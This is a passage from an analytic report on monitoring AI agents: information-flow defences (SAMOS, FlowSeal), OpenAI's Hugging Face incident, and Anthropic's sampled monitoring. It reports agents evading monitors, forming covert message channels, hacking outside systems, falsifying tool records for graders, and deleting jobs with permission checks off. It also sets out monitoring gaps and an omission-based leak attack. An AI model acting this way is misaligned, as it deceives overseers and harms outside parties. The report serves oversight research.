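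As in the FIDES tests, the labels were close to ideal, because the researchers chose suitable file labels for each office task.

### SAMOS: one label for each MCP tool

SAMOS reduces the labelling work by assigning labels to tools instead of data. Ntousakis (2026) describes it in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University published in May. All MCP calls pass through a gateway, and each tool has one label for the data it reads and one for the places it writes to. Each label is either high or low. The tool's developer or the firm's administrator can supply the labels. Optional entries list the files, websites and programs the tool needs.

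The gateway keeps one confidentiality level for the whole session and updates it after each tool call. Ntousakis applies this to a known attack on GitHub's MCP server, in which an instruction in a public bug report makes an agent copy private files into a public repository. Once the agent has read the public report, SAMOS blocks it from opening a private repository. FIDES's permitted-flow policy would let the agent read the private files but stop the later attempt to publish them.

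Blocking the read stops the attack earlier but also blocks legitimate work, such as comparing a public bug report with private code. Ntousakis suggests using separate sessions for data of different sensitivity. The thesis contains only this case study and does not measure how many ordinary tasks SAMOS would block.

A single label also works poorly for a tool that handles several kinds of data. GitHub's tool for reading files works on both public and private repositories, so neither "high" nor "low" is always right. Ntousakis proposes either splitting it into two tools or having it return a label with each result. GitHub's server can now label its results, but many other servers can't.

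A booking tool has the same problem with recipients. If the mortgage firm labelled the tool's destinations as low because some attendees are outsiders, a policy against sending high data to low destinations would also stop the assistant from booking a meeting with Ben about a client.

### FlowSeal: disclosure without copying

In all the attacks discussed so far, private data moves from one place to another. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can also disclose a fact by leaving something unchanged. Suppose an outsider shares a page listing five illnesses with the mortgage firm's assistant and asks it to delete any that do not match Dana Reyes's file. The assistant deletes four and leaves "depression". It has written nothing about her, but the outsider now knows that her file mentions depression.

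If all five illnesses seemed equally likely beforehand, the assistant has revealed about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5). A filter that searched its messages for medical terms would find none. Similarly, the unchanged value in CaMeL's interpreter leaks information because an observer can learn from the fact that it did not change.

Shim and colleagues tested this method against three increasingly elaborate prompts that told the agents to get consent before sharing. The method got the agents to reveal between 55 and 76 percent of the sensitive items. The agents apparently took the request as a task to tidy a page and did not recognise it as a request for information.

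FlowSeal, which Shim and colleagues published in September, decides outside the agent's conversation whether data may be written or shared. A firm first registers its sensitive records and lists their owners and permitted recipients. When the agent reads data through a tool, FlowSeal notes which of these records appear in the result. It then intercepts every call that writes or shares something. It allows calls to trusted recipients, blocks calls to banned ones, and has a separate language model check calls to unknown ones. This model compares the proposed output with the protected records and returns only "safe" or "blocked". It is instructed to look for indirect disclosure as well as copied text.

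Ordinary code guarantees that this check runs, but a language model still gives the verdict. FlowSeal's confidentiality proof therefore excludes cases in which the model wrongly returns "safe". In simulated tests, the deletion method still revealed 2.3 percent of sensitive items, and leakage across all eight attacks ranged from 0 to 3.3 percent.

A FIDES policy could block such an edit without evaluating its content, because the agent's choice of entries would inherit the restrictions on the client's file. FIDES checks its policies in code, although Shim and colleagues claim that it leaves enforcement to the model. FlowSeal's advantage is that it can allow a harmless message after the agent has read private data, at the risk of an occasional wrong verdict.

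FlowSeal completed 72.4 percent of ordinary tasks, nearly as many as the best alternative (75.9 percent), but none of those tasks required sensitive information. In tests where disclosure was legitimate and the data's owner had been told to consent if asked, only 32.7 percent of the sensitive items reached the recipient, compared with 61 to 86 percent under four other defences. The agent often did not ask for consent. A system like this could seriously hinder the mortgage firm, which has to share some client data with brokers.

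### Comparing the four systems

The completion figures below come from different tasks and models, so they do not rank the systems.

| System | Where the labels are | Who writes them | What escapes tracking | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | On values in a program | Developers label sources and write policies | Retries, timing and messages to other agents | About 29 to 33 points from policies on banking tasks |
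| Flowsh | On files, websites and running commands | The firm, for its files and websites | Changes to labels by other programs on the computer | 8 to 10 points with approvals, 16 to 35 without |
| SAMOS | On tools and sessions | Tool developers or administrators | Actions outside the gateway | Not measured |
| FlowSeal | On registered records and recipients | The data's owner, or software using existing access lists | Unregistered records and mistakes by the checking model | About 3.5 points on ordinary tasks, but most permitted disclosures |

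Flowsh and FlowSeal work without any changes by the tool's provider. Shim and colleagues connected FlowSeal to live Gmail and Notion accounts by adding code to the MCP client. In that test, the deletion method revealed 34.7 percent of sensitive items under an existing defence and none under FlowSeal. The test counted only facts that appeared word for word in Notion, which is a narrow measure for an attack based on omission. Flowsh needs only the user's computer, but it must give everything from one website the same label. It could distinguish private from public pages on GitHub if a trusted server supplied a label with each response.

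CaMeL needs an accurate description of what each tool returns. If the provider does not publish one, the firm can write it, but a later change to the tool's output could break programs that rely on that description. SAMOS depends most on the provider when one tool handles both public and private data. An administrator can label the whole tool as high without the provider's help, but the gateway would then treat every public file the tool reads as confidential.

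## OpenAI: monitored coding agents and an unreviewed shared service

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that a monitor was reading 99.9 percent of its internal coding agents' traffic. The figure did not include agents in training runs and evaluations. In May, some of those agents began exchanging messages through a shared internal service, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately. In July, agents communicating this way broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, a week after it ended.

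OpenAI employees had noticed the messages in late May and again in late June, so wider monitoring alone might not have prevented the break-in.

### What the 99.9 percent counts

The monitor for coding agents was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time. It received everything an agent had read and done, including messages, tool calls, tool outputs and the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). Serious cases went to a person within about 30 minutes. That is quick for a review of an agent's full record, but too slow to stop a tool call before it runs, as a guardrail could.

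By March, the monitor had found agents disguising commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had found no sabotage. The monitor had also flagged every case that employees reported independently, but this is a weak test because employees can only report what they notice. A monitor may also share the faults of the agents it checks if both use the same model. OpenAI also ran other monitors, including older models, on the same traces.

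For internal coding work, this is very high coverage of both traces and the fields within them. The missing 0.1 percent came mostly from custom or local set-ups. But a company with one million coding sessions and 100,000 evaluation runs could monitor 99.9 percent of the sessions and none of the evaluations. It could then truthfully report 99.9 percent coverage of coding traffic while monitoring only 90.8 percent of its agents' runs. The unmonitored runs may also be the riskiest, because developers sometimes turn safeguards off during evaluations to measure a model's full abilities.

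OpenAI later described its coverage more modestly. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) states that before the incident the company had monitored "a significant majority" of internal coding use and many of the training runs for its most advanced models. It does not explain the difference from the earlier figure of 99.9 percent. The monitors did not run on the evaluations involved in the incident, and it is unclear whether they covered the training run in which the first message appeared.

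### The detection record

The shared service supplied software packages, and agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart used it to leave one another messages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents together with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

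The service stored the messages, so this was mainly the second kind of uninspected channel, in which content is recorded but not checked. Network activity, an outage and unusual account use triggered the automatic alerts. The table follows the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | What was visible | To whom | Why its meaning was missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | A note asking other agents for a missing file | Other agents; also stored on the service | No known alert or human review |
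| Late May | An agent using the messages, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July incident |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an evaluation whose agents were exchanging messages | A security tool, then on-call staff | Staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An outage, then signs that agents had taken control of the service | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | Leaders did not know about the messages or understand their significance |
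| 19 July | Unusual account activity linked to the service | A security tool, then responders | Nothing yet connected it with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI's role in the break-in | The public | The first disclosure did not mention the messages or the earlier signs |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the responders correctly identified the messages. OpenAI's account of the alert gives no reason for letting the run continue. The responders may have thought the suspicious network activity was part of the assignment, because the agents' task in the evaluation, ExploitGym, was to exploit software. A rule to stop the run whenever supposedly separate agents communicated would not have required the responders to judge whether the activity was part of the assignment.

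On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident and took the service offline. It fixed the weakness that had given agents control and rebuilt the service, which incidentally cleared the messages. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day. OpenAI's response team had not known that it also needed to stop the agents from communicating.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. A security alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A monitor that depends on such sensors could become unreliable during an attack.

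On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement the following day and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the 19 July alert, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* later emphasised the signs that OpenAI had failed to act on. OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in a blog post the same day that they "should have".

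### One credential for many agents

Many research workloads used the same credential for the service, so a log that identified users only by credential could show that some agent wrote a message, but not which one. Such a log would not meet Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement for a foolproof way to identify the source of every request.

Investigators had to match the messages with agents' traces instead. METR took 100 messages at random and searched about 1,300 traces for the actions that had written them. It estimated that the agents in its dataset had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. This method works for an investigation after the event, but an on-call responder deciding whether to stop a run may not have time for it.

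OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July. This did not solve the attribution problem, because an agent could still write to the rebuilt service without a credential.

The agents also had trouble telling who had written what. Any agent could post under any name, and on 13 July one accidentally impersonated another. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published cryptographic keys that others could use to verify their messages. METR found one agent that apparently trusted a signed message without checking the signature.

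### Chains of thought as a second view

A service's records can show that an agent wrote something, but often not why. The agent's chain of thought may give the reason. For example, the agent that left the first message on 12 May had written in its chain of thought that it could communicate this way but that the attempt would probably fail. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

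After the incident, OpenAI reviewed chains of thought, actions and final outputs from millions of runs. It found that in rare cases, agents had already learned during training to communicate through improvised channels, even when they had not been given OpenAI's official collaboration tool. Often, an agent left a note for itself, and other agents that found the note realised they could use the same place to collaborate. A check that looked only for messages intended for other agents could therefore miss the start of such a channel.

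In one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common. OpenAI also found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during a training run that contributed to the same model, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it.

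According to the review, 93 percent of the tasks discussed in the messages were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Such tasks made up 22 percent of ExploitGym (198 of 898). Agents were also more likely to take part when they were allowed to reason for longer. A company that cannot monitor every evaluation could therefore start with long runs on unsolved tasks, although agents also misbehave on ordinary ones.

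OpenAI and METR disagree about whether agents managed to alter the evidence. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors receive. METR found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 traces, or about 7 percent. In some of these, the trace showed a command that the agent had not run. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to deceive an automatic grader rather than a person.

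OpenAI and METR may be describing different copies of the logs. But if a monitor received the same traces as METR and checked only the tool calls and outputs, it could be reading false records. METR's agents showed no comparable interest in changing their chains of thought, possibly because they did not expect a grader to read them. In their reasoning, the agents often stated openly that they wanted to falsify the record.

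Agents may not always be so open. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several organisations write that this kind of monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. They recommend using it alongside other safety methods.

### What METR could establish

METR's investigation supports the view that blocking one channel is not enough. Agents also left messages elsewhere on the service and exchanged files through outside websites. OpenAI estimates that the main location held at least 95 percent of the unauthorised communication on the service, and METR's understanding is similar. Anyone monitoring only that location would have seen most of the messages but could have missed an important one.

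METR searched all its traces for agents that considered telling a person about the hacking or cheating. It found between three and six, none of which tried to do so. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and others saw no obvious way to make a report. A few agents objected to the attack or declined to join it, but this did not alert human overseers.

METR's evidence has important gaps. Most traces lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and METR estimates that it had a little over 90 percent of the activity connected with the messages. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July, so they could not independently check most of the detection record. Their remit did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and they did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though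 METR says it noted any important redactions in its report.

The investigators also relied heavily on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the traces. That model powered about 5 percent of the agents involved in the incident. METR found errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out deception, although METR noticed no specific case of lying.

The analysis used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per trace. That total includes repeated searches and experiments, so routine monitoring would probably cost much less. Many of the traces contained millions of tokens, and a person could not have read them all in the available time.

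### Whether existing safeguards would have caught it

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its commercial products would have detected the incident as unsafe. It had turned these off to measure its models' full hacking abilities. The claim is a counterfactual, and OpenAI's evidence for it comes from three kinds of test:

| Safeguard | OpenAI's result | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work | Would have flagged high-risk answers in ExploitGym | The assigned work was itself dangerous |
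| System prompt and other product software | Attempts to compromise outside infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold | Preliminary experiments on a new evaluation |
| Auto-review, a second model that checks certain tool calls | Would have flagged most dangerous actions in each tested run | Tested on recorded runs, also in preliminary experiments |

The classifiers might well have prevented the attack, and METR thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But they would also have blocked much of the evaluation. If a classifier flags both authorised and unauthorised hacking, a responder cannot use its flags to tell when an agent has exceeded its task.

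The hundredfold reduction is more relevant, because the test measured whether agents left the permitted area while doing the same kind of task. It does not establish that the same reduction would have held for the agents in the incident, which were exposed to many persuasive messages from other agents. OpenAI does not say whether the new evaluation included such messages or how many runs it used.

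Auto-review normally checks tool calls that require elevated permissions, and either blocks a risky action or asks the user. Leaving a message on a service the agent is already allowed to use might not require those permissions. The replay also shows which recorded actions the reviewer would have flagged, but not what the agents would have done after a refusal.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an agent disguised a credential after a scanner blocked it. Because each step could look acceptable alone, OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole trace as it develops and can pause the session. OpenAI then reran agents with the new safeguards in a small set of situations where they had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be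 minor. Rerunning the agents let them respond to the safeguards, but OpenAI notes that they did not necessarily attempt the same actions the second time.

OpenAI also writes that its improved chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. This is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at finding this behaviour, so catching the same incident is weak evidence that it would catch a different one.

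A stronger test would fix the monitor in advance and run it on new incidents mixed with ordinary evaluations. It would measure missed cases, false alarms and the time between the first warning and the first serious harm. People would also have to respond to the alerts, because the responders on 27 June correctly traced the activity and still let the run continue.

### Changes to monitoring

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training runs and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in its more capable Astra class, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools. This addresses the main gap in the 99.9 percent figure. The monitors examine tool actions and sequences of activity as well as reasoning.

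OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alerts. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is building tools to stop all evaluations of a given type and to end a run automatically if nobody responds. It is also writing rules for when to escalate, including when agents coordinate without authorisation.

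Under such rules, the responders on 27 June would have had to justify continuing the run rather than stopping it. The drawback is that false alarms interrupt research. If a company started 20,000 agents and its monitor wrongly raised a severe alert for 1 percent of them, staff would have 200 false alarms to resolve. OpenAI has not published a false-alarm rate for the new system.

The service is no longer available in the research environment where the agents used it. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing other supporting services, and adding sensors to detect unusual behaviour on the underlying machines. These measures matter because an agent's trace shows only that agent's side of a shared channel. If another agent's trace is missing, a reviewer may need the service's records to find out who received a message.

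They may become more important if chains of thought become less informative. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought was "progressively diminishing". According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*, OpenAI's evaluations indicate that models are getting better at manipulating their reasoning and at working without writing out their reasoning.

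## Anthropic: sampled monitoring and a switch that also stopped logging

OpenAI gave a single monitoring rate, 99.9 percent, for its coding agents. Anthropic has published a separate rate for each kind of internal traffic, ranging from 100 percent down to 0.02 percent. Sampling at a low rate can catch behaviour that recurs hundreds of times, but it will usually miss something an agent does once.

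In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed two failures that higher sampling rates would not have prevented. In one, a setting turned off both the biological-weapons classifiers and the logging of what they flagged on a large body of traffic for eleven months. In the other, agents that the monitoring system did not cover deleted computing jobs, and Anthropic has no monitoring record that could show why.

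### How two monitors divide the traffic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (14 August 2026) describes how the company monitors internal use of its models. Two monitors, both Claude models, review exchanges after they happen. An exchange is one prompt and the model's completion. The prompt is everything the model receives for one step, including tool descriptions and earlier tool outputs. The completion is everything the model writes in that step, including its reasoning and any tool calls.

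The rates below come from a passage reproduced in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. A scaffold is the software that runs a model as an agent, and extended thinking is a written chain of thought.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Extended-thinking completions from the most common agent scaffolds | Completion only | All |
| Anything the completion-only monitor flags | Prompt and completion | All |
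| Tool calls that might have a serious effect, from the most common coding scaffolds | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other extended-thinking completions with signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, not consistently |

The monitors cover most but not all internal users. They also leave out some non-coding work, although Anthropic logs most of it.

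"All" in the first row means all completions, not all fields. If the mortgage firm's assistant ran under this system, the completion-only monitor could read the sentence about Dana Reyes's depression in the `notes` argument, because the model wrote it. The monitor could not read the client's file or the calendar company's tool description, so it would miss an instruction injected in either one unless the model repeated it.

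About half of all tokens from agent scaffolds reach the prompt-reading monitor at some point, according to a second commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). That share is well above the 25 percent sampling rate, probably in part because an agent's application resends the conversation at every step. One exchange from late in a run can therefore contain most of the run.

A second stage removes common false alarms and summarises what remains. It cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine problems, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*. Researchers read about 50 agent runs a week.

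### What a sampling rate means

If a monitor draws each exchange independently at a rate *r*, the chance that it reads at least one of *n* relevant exchanges is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

At 0.2 percent, 100 relevant exchanges give 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. An even chance requires 347 exchanges.

| Sampling rate | Chance of reading at least one of 10 | Chance of reading at least one of 100 | Exchanges needed for an even chance |
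|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | Almost 100% | 3 |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 14 |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 347 |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 3,466 |

The monitor can also miss relevant exchanges that it reads. If the two stages together detected only half of the relevant exchanges they received, the effective rate would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. The chance of catching at least one of 100 relevant exchanges would then be under 10 percent, and it would take 693 such exchanges to reach an even chance.

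*Anthropic Risk Report* summarises Anthropic's case for relying on a sample: a model would have to think about a harmful plan many times before it succeeded, so the monitors would catch it at least once. The commentary is sceptical, and the calculation supports the argument only at high sampling rates. With a 25 percent sample, the monitor would very probably read at least one of ten attempts, but with a 0.2 percent sample it would probably read none. The argument also applies poorly to accidents, which may happen only once.

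Anthropic samples most heavily where a tool call could have serious effects, which is a sensible use of limited monitoring. According to the same commentary, Anthropic leaves out steps without tool calls on the theory that they cannot be dangerous. The commentary's objection is that a model could use such a step to plan or to persuade the user.

The 18 percent figure also assumes that the system samples each of the 100 exchanges independently. If it selected whole runs, and all 100 exchanges belonged to the same run, the chance of reading any of them would be 0.2 percent. If they all came from an employee whom the monitors do not cover, the chance would be zero.

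Repeated context, by contrast, raises the chance that a monitor sees a harmful call. Suppose an agent makes a harmful tool call at step 5 of a 50-step run. The call appears in that step's completion and in the prompts of the next 45 steps. A monitor that received every prompt in full would have 46 chances to read the call, which at a sampling rate of 0.2 percent gives a combined chance of about 9 percent. This helps investigation more than prevention, because the call has already run by then.

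An agent might also avoid the monitored traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* acknowledges that a model with enough awareness of its situation could predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to turn off monitoring. When Anthropic asked several of its models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, they did not name these. The public version of the report omits the details to keep them out of search engines and training data. Outside testing by METR also found gaps in monitoring coverage.

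### What one exchange leaves out

Suppose a completion contains only a command to delete job 4471. Without the prompt, a monitor cannot tell who owns the job or whether the user asked to delete it. The prompt may answer both questions, but some problems are visible only across many exchanges. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic has caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests over time.

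The same is true of agents that influence one another. A third commentary, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), describes an experiment in which several Claude agents searched for training data that looks harmless but makes a model misbehave. One agent was uncomfortable with the task and decided to refine existing methods instead of looking for new ones. It recorded the decision in the agents' shared notebook, and others followed its example.

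The researchers were watching automatic scores, which stayed normal. A monitor that had sampled one of the later exchanges might have seen only an agent competently improving a known method. The explanation was in the notebook, which nobody read until three days later, when the researchers opened it because progress seemed slow.

### Eleven months without classifiers or flags

Anthropic uses outside contractors to chat with its models and give feedback on them. It first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the human-feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time and produced around 133 million exchanges.

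The cause was a setting intended only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the record of flagged traffic. If it had turned off only the blocking, reviewers could still have seen a list of flagged conversations. Without that record, a platform where the classifiers never ran looked the same as one where nobody asked about biological weapons.

The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic could review them later. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

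| Origin of flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming, in which people test a model's safeguards | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but did find a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. It reasons that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated contact over weeks. *Anthropic Risk Report* disputes this, arguing that someone stuck on a single step might need only one good answer.

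The treatment of the red-teaming transcripts is a more serious weakness. Anthropic writes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. A malicious contractor's questions could therefore look like assigned work. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378, they are too few to rule this out. If 34 of the 378 had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about 5 percent of the time.

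The review also depends on Sonnet 5, since staff would not have seen a conversation it failed to flag. Because Sonnet 5 read the people's messages, it could have missed an innocent-looking question that drew a dangerous answer.

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw in one of the platforms to obtain an API key. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. That model was available to them for about two weeks without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but its own monitoring had not flagged it.

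Counting flags each week might have exposed the missing classifiers much sooner. The later review produced 1,197 flags, or about 25 a week. The original classifiers might have flagged more or fewer, but red-teamers were deliberately asking about biological weapons, so even one week without a flag should have looked suspicious. Each platform would have needed its own count, because flags from other traffic would otherwise have hidden a count of zero.

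*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends that turning off a block should never turn off the log, and that operators should regularly send known harmful examples through a filter to check that it still raises an alarm. Keeping the log on would have preserved the flags, provided the classifiers kept running. Regular testing would have revealed the fault whether or not the classifiers were running, but only if the operators also tested the contractors' platforms.

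The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" while the gap was still open. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms a source of risk, and it now rates the February risk as low. It also now thinks it more likely that there are similar faults it does not know about.

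### The deleted jobs

The other failure left investigators with much less to examine. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster (a group of linked computers) with very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log this employee's use of AI or cover it with offline monitors. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and the monitors did not cover the sub-agents either. People discovered what was happening because one of the sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs.

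Anthropic thinks the deletion was accidental and that the agent meant to remove no jobs except its own. That is plausible, but without a monitoring record the company cannot confirm it. To settle the question, an investigator would need to know what the agent had read about who owned the jobs and what it had written in its reasoning.

A higher sampling rate would not have covered the unlogged traffic, because that traffic never reached the sampler. Any coverage figure based on Anthropic's logs would also leave it out.

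Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from bypassing the permission checks. But when it published the report, its offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of the sensitive clusters.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* suggests that the program that launches an agent should first write the task and its settings to a log that nobody can later edit. In this case, such a log could have shown that the sub-agents were starting without permission checks, but explaining the deletion would have required a record of the run itself.

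### Changes since July

The sampling rates are for Anthropic's system as of mid-July. Later that month, OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet through an outside partner's test environment and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems.

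Anthropic's statement *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. Unlike the two offline monitors, it blocks the tool call and ends the task. It also alerts a person. A similar classifier now runs in higher-risk training environments, with changes meant to avoid rewarding a model for evading it.

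The company has also extended offline monitoring to most other internal agent use involving its frontier models. The statement gives no new sampling rates, so the chance of catching a rare event in this added traffic is unknown. Anthropic is building further controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which is similar to what happened with the deleted jobs. Its longer-term goal, quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI analyse them.

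Anthropic's own search for incidents missed part of the traffic. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the July search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found another set with internet access that the search had overlooked. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Reading the original 141,000 more carefully would probably not have uncovered this incident, because the overlooked set was apparently not among them.

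Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from training, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and logs of sub-agents. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 percent) for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This search provides much stronger evidence than a random sample of 0.2 percent would have, although Claude would not have reviewed a transcript that lacked the signs used in the initial scan. Anthropic could run the search only because it had stored the transcripts.

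A newer method reduces the compute needed to check every conversation as it happens. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers describe a system that prompts Claude after each response to assess whether the conversation involves harm. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

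The method looks for misuse by people, but a similar check could in principle cover internal agents. With heavy traffic, even a 1 percent false-positive rate would produce far more alarms than researchers reading 50 runs a week could examine. The model also assesses its own conversation, so an injected instruction that misled it during the task might also mislead it during the assessment.

Independent evidence about Anthropic's monitoring remains limited. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Such a review can assess the company's reasoning, but it cannot establish whether the monitors read the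 traffic that the report assigns to them.

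## What the cases share and what full coverage would require

In most of the cases so far, somebody had recorded the content that mattered, but no check had read it.

| Case | Direction of flow | Field | Recorded | Read by a check | How it came to light | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLeak | Out, and between agents | Tool arguments, messages, shared memory, logs | Yes | Not by an audit of final outputs | Experiment | Redaction of messages and memory before delivery |
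| MCP servers | In | Tool descriptions and other metadata | Often only the current version | Rarely | Experiments and a security company's demonstration | Pinning, signing and review (proposed) |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | In, then out | E-mail text, then an image address | Probably | Yes, but three checks failed | Report by a security company | Fixes on Microsoft's servers |
| Guardrail products | In and out | Nested arguments, images, handoffs | If the customer turns it on | Only with added code | Product documentation and tests | Checks around each tool call |
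| OpenAI's shared service | Between agents, then out | Stored files and folder names | Yes | No | Alert about unusual account use | Service withdrawn, monitoring extended |
| Anthropic's contractor platforms | In and out | Contractors' questions and models' answers | Transcripts yes, flags no | No | Anthropic's disclosure | Classifiers turned on |
| Anthropic's deleted jobs | From agents to a computing cluster | Sub-agents' tool calls | No | No | People noticed the deletions | Controls on permission checks |

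The messages on OpenAI's shared service, the contractors' 133 million exchanges and most of what an output audit misses in AgentLeak were recorded but not read, so more storage would not have helped. The Copilot flaw and many of the poor scores on TraceSafe came from checks that read the content but did not interpret it correctly. Only the deleted jobs left no monitoring record, which is why Anthropic still cannot confirm what caused the deletions.

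No automatic check is known to have revealed any of the real incidents by recognising the content. An outside company reported the Copilot flaw, people noticed the missing jobs, and OpenAI traced its agents' activity from an alert about account use.

The cases differ in whether anyone intended harm. A filter that searches incoming text for injected instructions may catch a poisoned tool description, but it won't catch an agent that adds a client's diagnosis to an invitation unprompted or deletes the wrong jobs by mistake, because those cases involve no injected instructions.

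Full coverage also depends on the number of agents. When one assistant books a meeting, its full trace can contain everything that led to the booking, but on OpenAI's shared service the evidence was spread over the traces of about 1,200 agents. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, writes that within four hours these agents developed a way to cheat on the whole evaluation.

### Eight requirements

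To cover all of its agents' traffic, a firm would need:

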